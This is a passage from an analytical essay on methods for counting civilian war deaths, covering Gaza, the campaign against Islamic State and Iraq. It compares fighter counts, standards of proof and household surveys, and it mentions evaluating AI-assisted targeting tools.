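A third method requires no information about fighters, because it counts women, children and the elderly as civilians and leaves the status of the other men open. By 22 March 2025 the Health Ministry had identified 50,021 of the dead, whom OCHA breaks down into 8,304 women, 15,613 children, 3,839 elderly people and 22,265 men aged 18 to 59. The first three groups make up 55% of the identified dead.

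This figure is close to a minimum for the civilian share, since few women, children or people over 60 fight. Treating it as the full civilian share means counting every man in the middle group as a fighter, as the military-age male rule does.

The breakdown also depends on which office supplies it. Gaza's Government Media Office, another Hamas-run body, reported that women and children made up 61% of the same 50,021 deaths, while the ministry's list had them at 51%. Epstein argues that the media office's figures are false, because it has neither the authority nor the staff to collect death reports. The UN and many news outlets repeated the office's figures for months.

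### The civilian share under each count

The table below compares each count of fighters with the death toll on the same date. The fighter counts come from +972 Magazine and Epstein, and the tolls from OCHA. Where a count is dated only by month, the table gives a range from the toll at the start of that month to the toll at its end.

| Count | Date | Fighters killed | All recorded dead | Civilian share |
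|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army assessment for the government | December 2023 | 7,860 | 15,207–22,185 | 48–65% |
| Army spokesman | February 2024 | 13,000 | 27,131–30,035 | 52–57% |
| Army | August 2024 | 17,000 | 39,445–40,738 | 57–58% |
| Army, high confidence only | October 2024 | 14,000 | 41,615–43,204 | 66–68% |
| Hamas and Islamic Jihad officials | December 2024 | 6,500 | 44,382–45,553 | 85–86% |
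| Chief of staff | January 2025 | 20,000 | 45,553–47,460 | 56–58% |
| US intelligence | January 2025 | 10,000–15,000 | 45,553–47,460 | 67–79% |
| All men aged 18–59 | 22 March 2025 | 22,265 | 50,021 | 55% |
| Think tank citing the army | spring 2025 | 23,000 | 52,928 | 57% |
| Intelligence list, certain and probable | May 2025 | 8,900 | 52,928 | 83% |
| Intelligence list, certain only | May 2025 | 7,330 | 52,928 | 86% |

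The civilian share ranges from 57% to 86% across the last three rows, which are only weeks apart and have the same number of dead.

A Palestinian analyst relayed the low count from Hamas and Islamic Jihad officials to the reporters, and it includes members of the political wing. It agrees well with the Israeli list, but the two groups have an interest in hiding their losses.

The count of fighters killed and the death toll need to come from the same date because the toll kept growing. Dividing the army's August 2024 figure of 17,000 by the toll of May 2025 would give a civilian share of 68%, about ten points too high. Epstein also found that the ministry later revised its early tolls, moving many deaths back into the first three months of the war. He estimates an average of 312 deaths a day for those months, or roughly 26,800 by the end of 2023. With this revised total, the army's December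 count gives a civilian share of up to 71%.

Politicians' ratios are harder to match with any count. In May 2024, when the toll was 35,000, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that about one civilian had died for each militant. That ratio would mean about 17,500 dead fighters, more than the army claimed three months later.

The Washington Examiner's *Israel accepts Gaza Health Ministry’s estimate of 70,000 Palestinians killed during war* overstated the ratio of civilians to militants killed. It compared an Israeli claim of 22,000 dead fighters with a total toll of 71,667 and concluded that over three civilians had died for every militant. Those figures would mean 3.3 total deaths per militant, including the militant, and therefore 2.3 civilian deaths.

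### Estimating fighters from age and sex

Ayoub, Chemaitelly and Abu-Raddad (2024), in *Comparative analysis and evolution of civilian versus combatant mortality ratios*, tried to estimate the number of dead fighters without using an existing count. They reasoned that women in Gaza do not fight, so women's death rate measures the risk to civilians. If civilian men face the same risk, male deaths above that rate are deaths of fighters.

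They wrote this as a model in which each group of people, defined by sex and five-year age band, loses members in two ways:

deaths per unit of time = *μN* + *δN*

*N* is the number of people in the group. The civilian death rate *μ* is the same for everybody. The fighter death rate *δ* varies with age among males aged 15 to 65 and is zero for everyone else. A computer searches for the values of *μ* and *δ* that best reproduce the ages and sexes of the people who died.

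The ministry's list for 7 to 26 October 2023 contained 3,843 males and 2,902 females. A rough calculation assumes that all the females were civilians and that an equal number of civilian males died. On that assumption, about 2,902 of the males were civilians and the other 941, or 14% of the dead, were fighters. The full model, which uses the actual make-up of the population, gives 12.7%.

| War | Fighters' share of deaths (95% interval) | Civilian share |
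|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 62.1% (57.6–66.2%) | 38% |
| 2014 | 51.1% (47.1–54.9%) | 49% |
| 7–26 October 2023 | 12.7% (9.7–15.4%) | 87% |

Ayoub and colleagues also divide *μ* by *δ* to get an "index of killing civilians". The index was 7.01 for October 2023, and they take any value of 1 or more as evidence that civilians are the "primary focus" of a war.

This does not follow, because the index averages both rates over the whole population. It is in effect the number of dead civilians divided by the number of dead fighters, and does not compare the danger to one civilian with the danger to one fighter. If Gaza's population of 2.2 million included about as many fighters as there are names in the Israeli database, the model's estimates imply that 1.8% of fighters and 0.27% of civilians died in those weeks. A fighter was then nearly seven times as likely to die. The estimated shares may still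 be right, but they are weak evidence of whom the army was aiming at.

### Did civilian men and women run the same risk?

The model depends on the assumption that they did. Ayoub and colleagues compared their results for the earlier wars with the records of B'Tselem, an Israeli human rights organisation that investigated each death. The model counted substantially more of the dead as fighters than B'Tselem had. They attribute the difference to young civilian men being more exposed than women, for example because they go out to fetch food. The model would then count the extra deaths as fighters, and its civilian shares would be too low.

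B'Tselem's labels could also be wrong in the other direction. Israel's account of the 2014 war classed 44% of the dead as militants and 36% as civilians, and left 20% unclassified. The model's 51% would be correct if about a third of the unclassified people were militants.

A better test is to look at people who hardly ever fight. If civilian risk did not depend on sex, boys and girls would die in nearly equal numbers, and so would old men and old women. The death lists that Ayoub's team and Epstein used allow the comparison:

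| Male deaths per female death | Children | Aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 2014 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 7–26 October 2023 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| October 2023 to March 2025 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

(Children are under 15 in the first three rows and under 18 in the last, which may therefore include a few teenage fighters. The figures for the elderly in the two earlier wars come from only about 50 deaths in 2008–09 and 110 in 2014.)

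The assumption was nearly right for October 2023, when Israel was mostly bombing from the air and many people died at home with their families. It was wrong for the two earlier wars, where the model's figures were higher than B'Tselem's, and it is wrong for the current war as a whole. For the same reason, the 87% from the first three weeks is not a sound estimate for the following year and a half. By the end of 2023, 58% of the child deaths in the ministry's records had occurred, compared with 41% of the deaths of men aged 18 to 45.

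Occupation is one reason risk differs among civilians, and the difference can be severalfold. Incardona, Bellerba and colleagues (2026), in *Mortality risk for healthcare workers and journalists in the Gaza Strip*, found that by April 2024 journalists had died at 1.4 to 3.7 times the rate of adult men, depending on the lists used. Health workers also died at higher rates than other adults, though the comparison did not separate men from women. Together the two groups had lost about 600 people, so they can account for only a small part of the difference between male and female deaths.

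Instead of assuming equal risk, we can ask how the answer changes with the assumption. On the March 2025 list, 8,304 women and 22,265 men were between 18 and 59. The number of adult men in Gaza is close to the number of adult women. If civilian men died at *r* times the rate of women, about 8,304 × *r* of the dead men were civilians and the rest were fighters:

| Risk to civilian men compared with women (*r*) | Civilian men killed | Fighters killed | Civilian share of all deaths |
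|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 2,300 | 20,000 | 60% |
| 1 (equal risk) | 8,300 | 14,000 | 72% |
| 1.33 (as for boys and girls) | 11,000 | 11,300 | 77% |
| 1.58 (as for people over 60) | 13,100 | 9,100 | 82% |

The last row nearly matches the intelligence list's 8,900 fighters and 83%. This is encouraging because the two methods share almost no data, but part of the agreement may be luck. Men of 25 may take more risks than men of 65 when looking for food, or they may be quicker to flee.

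If all 20,000 fighters the army counted as dead were in the ministry's records, as in the first row, civilian men must have been only about a quarter as likely to die as women. Nothing in the figures for children or the elderly suggests that. Either the army's count was too high, or thousands of dead fighters were missing from the ministry's records.

Oded Hen, a doctoral student in philosophy, objects to this way of reasoning in the Lieber Institute's *What Aggregate Civilian-Combatant Ratios Tell Us, And What They Don’t* (2026). He argues that a skewed sex ratio can come from where people go and what they do, and that relabelling a few groups can change the result substantially. The tables above support both points. His main conclusion is that no ratio for a whole war can show that an army broke the law, because the rule on excessive harm applies to each attack and to what the commander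 knew at the time. That is correct, and the same objection applies equally to politicians who cite a low ratio as proof of restraint.

### What would change the 83% figure

The reporters' own sources said the intelligence list was too short. It omits members whose bodies nobody could identify and people who fought without belonging to either group. Epstein adds that captured personnel files leave out the smaller militias and anyone who joined later.

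Some of these omissions are not errors. A man who picks up a rifle without joining an armed group counts as a civilian, though not as a protected person. The list also leaves out Hamas mayors and ministers, whom Israel considers legitimate targets but the reporters do not. The list may be too long under the ICRC's narrower definition, which treats members of a military wing as civilians if they have no lasting combat role.

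The list leaves out wartime recruits, and American intelligence estimated that Hamas took on about 15,000 new members during the war. If they died at the same rate as the people on the list, 19%, another 2,800 fighters died, and the civilian share falls from 83% to 78%. To reach the ratio of two civilians per militant that an army spokesman claimed in December 2023, some 8,700 unlisted fighters would have to have died, almost as many as the dead on the list. Netanyahu's one-to-one ratio would require about 26,500 dead fighters in total, but the recorded dead probably include fewer than 24,000 men aged 18 to 59.

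The death toll may be too low as well. Spagat and Pedersen, in *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict*, estimated from a household survey that 75,200 people had died violently by early January 2025, when the ministry had recorded 49,090. Fighters make up 17% of the recorded dead if we go by the intelligence list. Adding the unrecorded deaths would raise the civilian share if fewer than 17% of them were fighters, and lower it if more were.

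Epstein expects many of the missing dead to be fighters, because fighters often die in tunnels or remote places and Hamas pressures their families to keep quiet. If 10,000 deaths were missing and half were unlisted fighters, the civilian share would be 78%. If none were, it would be 86%. But fighters who died in tunnels may already be on the Israeli list without being in the ministry's toll. Adding them to the toll raises the civilian share slightly, because total deaths increase while the number of fighters stays at 8,900. The list may also include the more than 1,600 militants who died inside Israel during and after the October attack, but the published figures do not make this clear. If it includes all of them, the civilian share in Gaza was 86%.

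Critics of the Health Ministry doubt the toll itself. In *Debunking the Genocide Allegations*, Orbach, Boxman and colleagues (2026) cite Hamas documents that they say have required officials since 2014 to describe all dead fighters as "innocent citizens". They also accuse the ministry of hiding natural deaths among the war dead, inflating the number of women and children, and leaving out the names of fighters.

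Evidence supports part of this. The ministry removed nearly 4,000 entries from its lists between June 2024 and March 2025, and its head of health information admitted that some of those people had died naturally or were alive in prison. Epstein shows that the ministry also adjusted a vague category of deaths from "media reports", which at one point numbered 15,070, to keep the total unchanged when it revised its lists. He still concludes that the March 2025 list largely reflects real deaths.

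These faults affect some methods much more than others. An order to label fighters as civilians cannot affect a toll that doesn't separate the two. If 5,000 of the recorded deaths were natural or invented, the civilian share under the intelligence list would fall only from 83% to 81%. That list would yield two civilians per militant only if about half of the ministry's recorded deaths were false entries. Estimates from age and sex are more vulnerable, because the ministry would change the pattern they rely on if it left out young men or added women.

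Orbach and colleagues also say the ministry's data show no significant change in who died compared with the 2014 war. B'Tselem's records for 2014 do not fit that claim. Women and girls were 22% of the dead in those records, compared with 33% on the ministry's list of March 2025.

The Israeli army confirmed that the database exists, but its position on the numbers changed. When +972 Magazine and Local Call first asked, in late July 2025, the army described its counting as a complex intelligence process and did not dispute the figures. Three weeks later, after the Guardian asked about the same data, the army asked to "rephrase" its answer and called the figures incorrect, without offering others.

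The army may have had other numbers. Epstein cites a report that by September 2024 the army had fully identified about 10,000 dead combatants, more than the database showed eight months later. The additional dead might be members of smaller groups or men who died in Israel. Outsiders cannot check, because the reporters received the totals without the names and could not verify the captured documents used to produce those totals.

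In January 2026, Israeli media quoted senior officers as accepting that about 70,000 Palestinians had died (Reuters, 2026). A military spokesman replied that the reports did "not reflect official data" (The New Arab, *Israel denies accepting Gaza health ministry death toll*). All Israel News' *Gaza death toll* puts the Israeli estimate of dead fighters at that time at around 25,000, which would make the civilian share about 65%. The army said it was still checking the Gaza health ministry's list to decide which of the dead had been fighters.

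## Which harms are counted and how much proof is required

The disputes over drone strikes and Gaza were mostly about who was a civilian. But even someone everyone accepts as a civilian can be missing from the statistics, because the people compiling them do not record that kind of harm or consider the evidence too weak.

One example is a set of American air strikes in Iraq and Syria on the night of 2 February 2024. According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), the strikes hit more than 85 targets, which an American official said AI had helped to identify. Up to three civilians died, according to local reports. The United States accepted one death, that of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres from a parked car when a strike hit it. The military later said it could not tell whether AI had played a part in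 that strike. The American count gives about one civilian death per 100 targets, and the local count gives up to 3.5. Neither figure includes the damage to the al-Rawi family's house. The local reports also mention up to five dead medics from an Iranian-backed Iraqi force. The law protects medics, but a count of civilian deaths may leave out those who belong to an armed force.

### From deaths to lost services

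The narrowest counts include only deaths. *Guidance on Casualty Recording* (2019), a manual from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), also covers injuries, but in wartime the office has generally recorded only deaths and injuries that weapons caused directly. The UN mission in Libya, for example, left out people who were tortured, abducted, or executed after capture, and anyone who died indirectly from the fighting. The counts are limited this way because UN staff verify each casualty individually, which they can rarely do for indirect deaths.

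The US Department of Defense had no official definition of civilian harm until December 2023. According to CIVIC (2024), a group that works to protect civilians in war, the delay held up changes to military doctrine. The definition in the department's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023) covers deaths, physical injuries, and "damage to or destruction of civilian objects". The destruction of an ordinary home fits this definition but may never be assessed, because regional commanders decide when damage to buildings needs an assessment and may limit assessments to certain types of site on the military's no-strike list.

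Lost livelihoods and interrupted water supplies come under a looser part of the American definition. The Department considers "other adverse effects" on civilian life "to the extent practicable", provided they are more than "mere inconveniences". The Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, calls this too narrow. The criticism is reasonable, since staff who only have to consider an effect will seldom quantify it. The Department could answer that a bakery's closure is much harder to trace to a particular strike than a death is. If a bridge or power station that serves both an army and civilians is a military objective, its destruction does not count as damage to a civilian object, no matter how many homes lose electricity.

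The Explosive Weapons Monitor's *Methodology* covers a wider range of harms. Besides deaths and injuries, the project records incidents that affect civilians' access to healthcare, education, humanitarian aid, food and water.

People also die later, of disease or hunger. OHCHR calls a death indirect if it results from a loss of access to essentials such as food or healthcare, and the war made that loss worse. Deaths from deliberate starvation count as direct because starvation is a method of war. According to Every Casualty Counts' *SDG indicator 16.1.2 and OHCHR Guidance on Casualty Recording*, the UN's development goal on reducing violence covers both direct and indirect deaths. A list of strikes omits someone who died of untreated diabetes, so estimates of non-violent excess deaths, such as those for Gaza, come from surveys and statistical models.

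| Harm | US Department of Defense | OHCHR's usual practice in war | Explosive Weapons Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or injury from a weapon | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Damaged home | Yes, but commanders decide whether to assess it | No | If it is an attack on civilian infrastructure |
| Damaged hospital | Yes | No, though staff may monitor it separately | Yes |
| Lost livelihood | Considered where practicable | No | Not listed |
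| Later death from disease | Considered where practicable | No | Not listed |

Which of two AI tools looks more harmful can depend on which harms we count. Suppose one tool proposes a house as a target, and the strike kills four civilians. Another proposes a pumping station that an army uses, and the strike kills nobody that day, but ten people later die from dirty water. The second tool looks harmless if we count only deaths from weapons, but it led to more than twice as many deaths as the first if we also count indirect ones.

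### How much proof a death needs

The American test is whether a military operation "more likely than not" harmed civilians, meaning a probability of about 50%. Under the December 2023 rules, a report meets this standard if there is reason to believe that American forces killed civilians and no stronger reason to believe they did not, even if nobody has examined any imagery.

In an earlier check, staff compare a report's date, time and location with the military's records of its operations. If they find no operation that could have caused the harm, they may recommend going no further. The rules tell staff to look for missing details themselves, so the military formally bears the burden of investigating. But a true report can still be dropped because the military's records are incomplete.

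During the war against Islamic State, the coalition rejected reports of civilian harm when it had too little evidence to confirm them. In one release CENTCOM, the American command for the Middle East, listed 207 reports as "non-credible" because there was "insufficient information" to conclude that a coalition strike had more likely than not harmed civilians. The term suggests that a report was false, but it included cases in which the coalition did not know. The 2023 rules required staff to stop using it.

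The UN's preferred standard is "reasonable grounds to believe" that a certain number of people died at a given place and date in connection with the conflict. OHCHR does not attach a probability to this. Lawyers usually treat the phrase as a lower bar than "more likely than not", but it is demanding in practice because staff should generally find two further independent sources for each piece of information, or one if the original source is a reliable witness. Staff must pursue every allegation within their remit, so the burden is on them rather than the families, but they do not count deaths they cannot verify. In Syria, UN staff counted a killing only if they had the date, the place, and the victim's first name, family name and father's name. OHCHR warns that leaving out unidentified people can skew a record, for instance if most of them are women and children.

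Britain has never published its standard of proof for civilian harm. It has dropped more than 4,300 bombs on Iraq and Syria and claims to have killed over 4,000 fighters, but admits to killing only one civilian, a motorcyclist who rode into a drone's target area in March 2018. The Americans have no record of a coalition strike that fits this description. Wilmot suggests in *Benefit of the Doubt* that Britain may require stronger evidence than the United States does. In 2019 the armed forces minister said that Britain had evidence of only one civilian death but was not claiming that it had killed no others. Coalition partners told the BBC that they had flagged other incidents to the Royal Air Force, and American officials said the British were "looking for certainty".

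The stricter threshold is therefore a reasonable inference, but nobody outside the government can confirm it. When Airwars took the Ministry of Defence to a tribunal in 2023, an official from the department that had overseen the strikes said he did not know what standard of proof the military used. Wilmot argues that a high standard shifts the burden of proof to Iraqi and Syrian civilians, who can hardly meet it unless the military investigates its own strikes. The tribunal ruled for the ministry but found that the lack of any published procedure could damage public confidence, as quoted in Airwars' *Secrecy around UK military civilian harm ‘risks undermining public confidence’*.

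In April 2026 the UK Ministry of Defence (2026) released a summary of an independent study, which called British precautions "highly effective" and cited the absence of mass-casualty incidents. According to Airwars, the study also found that Britain had no unified policy on civilian harm and recommended new procedures for tracking and investigating it. Without those procedures, the absence of known incidents is weak evidence that the precautions work.

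Airwars' *Methodology* uses grades instead of a single threshold:

- Confirmed: the attacker has accepted responsibility.
- Fair: two or more credible sources reported the harm, and the attacker was probably or certainly active nearby on that date.
- Weak: only one source reported the harm.
- Contested: sources disagree about who was responsible, or about whether civilians came to harm.
- Discounted: the dead were fighters, somebody else was probably responsible, or there were probably no civilian casualties.

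Airwars' main total counts incidents graded "confirmed" or "fair". Its researchers have to find the public reports, but once two credible sources agree, others must show that the report is wrong. Airwars also gives a minimum and a maximum death toll. Every Casualty Counts' *Rules that casualty recorders apply to assigning status* describes such ranges as a way to handle sources that report different numbers for the same incident. The true death toll could be lower than the minimum because some fair incidents may be false, and the minimum also misses deaths that never reach the news or social media. The grades also vary between wars. For Gaza, Airwars uses "weak" as a placeholder for incidents that still lack corroboration of the harm or of the likely attacker.

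| Who is counting | What the main total requires | Who has to find the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| US military | Harm more likely than not | The military, after a report matches one of its operations |
| OHCHR | Reasonable grounds to believe, with corroboration | UN staff |
| Britain | Unpublished, apparently close to certainty | In practice, the victims |
| Airwars | Two credible sources, or an admission | Airwars, then anyone who disputes the report |

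Under the presumption of civilian status, a person whose status is in doubt is treated as a civilian, but possible deaths are usually left out of the total when it is unclear whether a strike killed anyone.

### The war against Islamic State under two tests

The American-led coalition began bombing Islamic State in 2014. Airwars' *U.S.-led Coalition in Iraq & Syria* lists 3,009 alleged incidents of civilian harm, and the number of deaths depends on which of them we accept:

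| Incidents accepted | Number of incidents | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Those the coalition accepts | 368 | 1,475 |
| Airwars' confirmed and fair | 1,561 | 8,264–13,360 |
| Confirmed, fair and weak | 1,996 | 10,661–16,181 |
| Confirmed, fair, weak and contested | 2,780 | 18,540–28,765 |

At the top of its page, Airwars attributes its main total to all 3,009 incidents, but the breakdown further down shows that the total comes from 1,561. The contested incidents add the most deaths, but they include strikes that some sources blamed on the coalition and others on Russia. Those deaths may well be real but not caused by the coalition.

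The gap widens if we count injuries. Airwars' minimum for deaths is 5.6 times the coalition's figure. The coalition has confirmed 426 injuries and Airwars lists at least 5,936, so the ratio for deaths and injuries together is 7.5. Explosions usually injure more people than they kill, but both records contain more deaths than injuries, so both probably omit many injured people.

The choice of test also changes the calculated harm per strike. Airwars' *US-led Coalition in Iraq & Syria*, an archived version of the same page from 2025, lists 34,790 strikes and slightly lower death totals. The rate is therefore 4 civilian deaths per 100 strikes by the coalition's figures and 24 to 38 by Airwars'.

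Most of the gap comes from incidents that the coalition does not accept. Airwars' minimum death count is 6,789 higher than the coalition's total, and Airwars' main total includes 1,193 more incidents. If those incidents killed as many people as Airwars' average of at least 5.3 each, they would account for about 6,300 deaths, or 93% of the gap. The rest would come from the coalition counting fewer deaths in the incidents it accepts.

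It is harder to tell how many of those incidents the coalition rejected and how many it never assessed, because no published figures divide the deaths this way. According to CENTCOM, the coalition had received 1,820 reports of possible civilian casualties by the end of 2017. It had found 220 credible, and 406 were still open. The other 1,194, about two thirds, must have been rejections or duplicates.

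We can use these numbers to estimate how much the backlog of open reports lowered the official death count. Common Dreams (2017), a progressive news site, reported that Airwars had counted 5,961 civilian deaths by October 2017, against the coalition's official figure of 801. The coalition had accepted 16% of the reports it had closed, with an average of 3.8 deaths each. If it had closed all 406 open reports and accepted 16% of those too, its total would have risen by about 240, which is less than 5% of the gap. Accepting every open report would have added only around 1,500 deaths, or 30% of the gap. The rest must have come from rejected reports, lower counts within accepted ones, and incidents never reported to the coalition. The published numbers do not show how many incidents went unreported.

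Responsible Statecraft (2022), an American foreign policy magazine, reported that the coalition announced the results for 68 later cases in March 2022. It found 10 credible and 53 non-credible, and the other 5 were duplicates. The acceptance rate was 15%, nearly the same as in 2017. The coalition counted 18 deaths, while Airwars estimated 45 to 166 for the same incidents. There was no backlog in this batch, so the difference comes entirely from how the coalition judged the reports.

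A low acceptance rate would be justified if most reports were false, but investigations suggest that the coalition's test missed many more real incidents than it kept out false ones. Stephen Townsend, an American general, wrote that Airwars' assertions were "often unsupported by fact", as The Intercept's *Coalition Airstrikes in Raqqa Killed at Least 1,600 Civilians* (2019) recounts. Monitoring groups replied that American personnel rarely interviewed witnesses and tended to admit only deaths that their own surveillance had recorded. In the Syrian city of Raqqa, investigators counted more than ten times as many civilian deaths as the American tally. Common Dreams also cites a New York Times investigation, which found that coalition strikes killed civilians about 31 times as often as the coalition reported. These multiples may not hold everywhere, because investigators may choose to visit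 the worst-hit places.

### False reports and missed reports

Any threshold lets in some false reports and keeps out some true ones. Suppose an army receives 100 reports, each about a different strike, and somebody has correctly estimated the probability that each is true. The expected number of true reports is the sum of these probabilities:

| Probability of being true | Reports | Counted at 50% | Counted at 90% | Expected to be true |
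|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| 70% | 30 | 30 | 0 | 21 |
| 40% | 30 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 10% | 20 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 20 | 54 |

With a 50% threshold, the army counts 50 reports, of which about 10 are false, and misses about 14 true ones. With a 90% threshold, it counts only 20 reports, of which just one is likely to be false, but misses about 35 true ones. The stricter threshold makes each counted report more likely to be true, but it leaves the total much further below the actual number of true reports, which is about 54.

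The right threshold depends on which mistake is worse. If a false report does harm *F* and a missed one does harm *M*, the army should accept a report with probability *p* of being true when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If falsely reporting civilian harm is as bad as missing it, the threshold of proof should be 50%. A 90% threshold makes sense only if a false report is nine times as bad as a missed one. That ratio might be defensible for punishing a pilot, but it is hard to justify for counting the civilians an air campaign has killed.

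The total under the 50% standard came close to the expected number because the army left out about as many true reports as it counted false ones. These errors don't always balance. If each of the 100 reports had a 40% chance of being true, the army would count none of them, although about 40 would be true. If each had a 60% chance, it would count all 100, although only about 60 would be true.

Large numbers of poorly documented reports can therefore hide a lot of harm. Suppose a tenth of the 1,194 reports the coalition had closed by the end of 2017 were duplicates, and each of the others had a one-in-five chance of being true. The coalition would have been right to reject each one under its own test, but about 215 of them would have been true, nearly as many as the 220 it accepted.

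Adding up the probabilities gives a better total than applying any threshold, but it requires assessors to record a probability for each report instead of a verdict. If they record only verdicts, changing the threshold distorts trends just as changing the labelling rule does. In the example, an army that raised its threshold from 50% to 90% in the year it introduced an AI targeting tool would report 60% fewer harmful strikes, even if the tool made no difference.

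## Incident records compared with household surveys

Lowering the standard of proof adds more reports to a total, but it can't add deaths that nobody reported. Casualty recorders respond by searching harder for individual incidents. Demographers instead ask a random sample of households who has died, and scale the answers up to the whole population. A third technique, capture–recapture, uses the overlap between incomplete lists to estimate how many deaths are on none of them.

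Incident records and household surveys can produce very different totals. For Iraq between March 2003 and mid-2006, estimates of violent deaths range from under 80,000 to over 600,000.

### Compiling a record of incidents

Iraq Body Count, a volunteer-run group, has recorded civilian deaths in Iraq since the American-led invasion of 2003. Sloboda, Dardagan and colleagues report in *Iraq Body Count* that its staff search more than 200 news outlets every day. They need that many because no single outlet covered more than 43% of the incidents in the database between January 2006 and September 2008.

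The staff record at least the date, the place and the number of civilians killed from each report. When they can, they also record up to about twenty other details, such as the weapon, the attacker and the victims' ages. They compare reports so that they count a bombing covered by ten newspapers only once. If equally credible reports disagree about how many people died, or whether some of the dead were civilians, the database shows a minimum and a maximum. Three members check each entry before it is published.

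Some deaths reach the group only as monthly totals from morgues and hospitals. The staff use a total only if it is specific enough about place and time to compare with the deaths they have already recorded. *The violent death toll from the Iraq War* (Spagat, 2024) describes how the staff do this for Baghdad. They subtract the deaths already documented in the city that month from the morgue's total. If the morgue received 1,000 bodies and the database already had 400 deaths, they would add 600. This avoids double counting, but it subtracts too many deaths if some of the 400 never passed through the morgue.

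By May 2011 the database contained more than 110,000 civilian deaths. It leaves out fighters, people who died of disease, and anyone injured in an incident that killed no civilians.

Incident records tie each death to an event, so researchers can compare weapons and attackers. In a study of 14,196 incidents, Sloboda's group found that incidents with civilian deaths killed four civilians on average. The average was 17 for air-launched bombs and combined air and ground attacks. An evaluation of a targeting tool needs the same kind of breakdown by weapon and attacker.

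The main weakness of incident records is their patchy coverage of small incidents. Almost every outlet reports attacks that kill more than ten people, but even the local press is inconsistent in reporting those that kill fewer than three. Small incidents are also the most common. Of the incidents in the group's records, 45% killed one person and 75% killed no more than three.

Iraq Body Count could test its coverage in 2010, when WikiLeaks published the American military's incident logs. From a sample, Sloboda and colleagues estimated that 64,000 deaths were in both sources, 27,000 were only in Iraq Body Count, and 15,000 were only in the logs. Most of those 15,000 had died in incidents that killed one or two people. Some of the 27,000 were only in Iraq Body Count because the military had recorded them as combatants, while people on the ground called them civilians. This happened especially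 after large air operations.

### Surveying households in Gaza

Survey researchers start from people instead of events, so they can find deaths that no reporter or hospital heard about. The Gaza Mortality Survey, which produced the estimate of 75,200 violent deaths mentioned earlier, ran from 30 December 2024 to 5 January 2025. Spagat and Pedersen describe each step of the survey.

The first step was to choose households. Fighting and Israeli restrictions closed three of Gaza's five governorates to the interviewers, so they worked in Khan Younis and Deir al-Balah, where most displaced people were living. They covered 200 small areas: 70 ordinary census areas, 41 blocks in schools and other public buildings used as shelters, and 89 blocks of tents. In the shelters and tents, they interviewed only families from the three closed governorates. They picked ten households at random in each area,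 2,000 in all, and only 58 of those they approached refused.

One respondent aged 16 or over listed everyone who had been living in the household on 6 October 2023, the day before the war began. The interviewer asked what had happened to each person only after the list was complete. This order makes it harder to add a dead cousin from another household, whose own family might also report him. If someone had died, the respondent said whether the cause was violence or something else.

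The 2,000 households had contained 9,729 people, of whom 393 had died violently. If everyone in the sample counts equally, each violent death represents about 217 deaths in Gaza, for a total of 85,200. But the sample had too many men and too many small households, so Spagat and Pedersen adjusted how much each person counted until the sample matched Gaza's population by age and sex, home governorate, household size and type of dwelling. That lowered the estimate to 75,200.

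| | Survey estimate | 95% interval | Health Ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent deaths | 75,200 | 63,600–86,800 | 49,090 |
| Women, children and people over 64, as a share of violent deaths | 56.2% | 50.4–61.9% | 54.0% |
| Excess non-violent deaths | 8,540 | 4,540–12,500 | no figure |

The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with a standard error of 5,920. Neighbours often die in the same strike, and unequal survey weights add noise, so the 393 deaths in the sample provide less information than 393 unrelated, equally weighted deaths would. The interval is about as wide as one from a simple random sample with 160 violent deaths.

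The ministry's count of violent deaths was 35% below the survey's estimate, but the mix of ages and sexes was similar. The survey also estimated 16,300 non-violent deaths, of which about 7,700 would have been expected in peacetime. The other 8,600 or so equal about a ninth of the violent deaths. One earlier projection had put non-violent deaths at up to four times the violent ones, though conditions got worse after the survey, with a famine in Gaza City by August 2025.

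The interval reflects only the random error from sampling households. It doesn't account for families in which everyone died, since nobody was left to interview, or for people who had stayed in the closed governorates. Spagat and Pedersen calculate that the true toll could be 7% to 27% higher if those areas were deadlier. They also treated all of an estimated 12,200 missing people as alive. However, some respondents may have reported deaths from outside their household, which would make the estimate too high.

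### The dispute over the Gaza sample

In June 2026 the demographer Sergio DellaPergola and the data analyst Mark Zlochin challenged the survey in a letter to the journal that had published it. Eyal (2026) reports in *Top demographers challenge Gaza mortality study, warn of possible double counting* that they used location data from the interviewers' devices to argue that the teams mostly visited homes along main roads and almost entirely missed the side streets. They also suspect that families split up by the war reported the same deaths twice. AlphaGalileo's *Study Challenges Reliability of Widely Cited Gaza Mortality Survey*, a university press release, adds that the survey's estimate of imprisoned Gazans does not match independent figures.

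Zlochin reports in The Jewish Chronicle's *Why the Lancet study suggesting a far higher Gaza death toll* (2026) that one team did 8% of the interviews but recorded a quarter of the violent deaths. The households it interviewed averaged 3.7 people, 28% of them children, whereas the average household in Gaza has 5.5 people, about half of them children. A second team also found high mortality, and its households were even smaller.

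Spagat and Pedersen had reported the first team's results themselves. Without that team, their estimate falls to 64,100 (interval 54,100 to 74,100). They explained that three of the team's areas were in shelters that gave priority to bereaved families, and five were in heavily attacked places. Interviews with a supervisor present showed no discrepancies with the rest. Zlochin replies that in one location the team found deaths in 10 of 20 households, while another team a few buildings away found none. He writes that excluding both unusual teams lowers the estimate by more than a fifth and brings the gap with the ministry within the margin of error.

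If violence is concentrated in certain places, even an honest survey will send some teams to the worst of them, so dropping teams because they found many deaths makes the estimate too low. The odd household sizes are better evidence of a problem. The survey measured household size as of the day before the war, so wartime deaths cannot explain them. Weighting can correct for having too many small households in the sample, but it cannot correct the estimate if those households are unrepresentative of small households in general.

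Reducing the survey's estimate by slightly more than a fifth would still leave nearly 60,000 violent deaths, well above the ministry's count of 49,090. The evidence that the ministry missed deaths is therefore stronger than the evidence that it missed 35% of them.

### Estimating the deaths on no list

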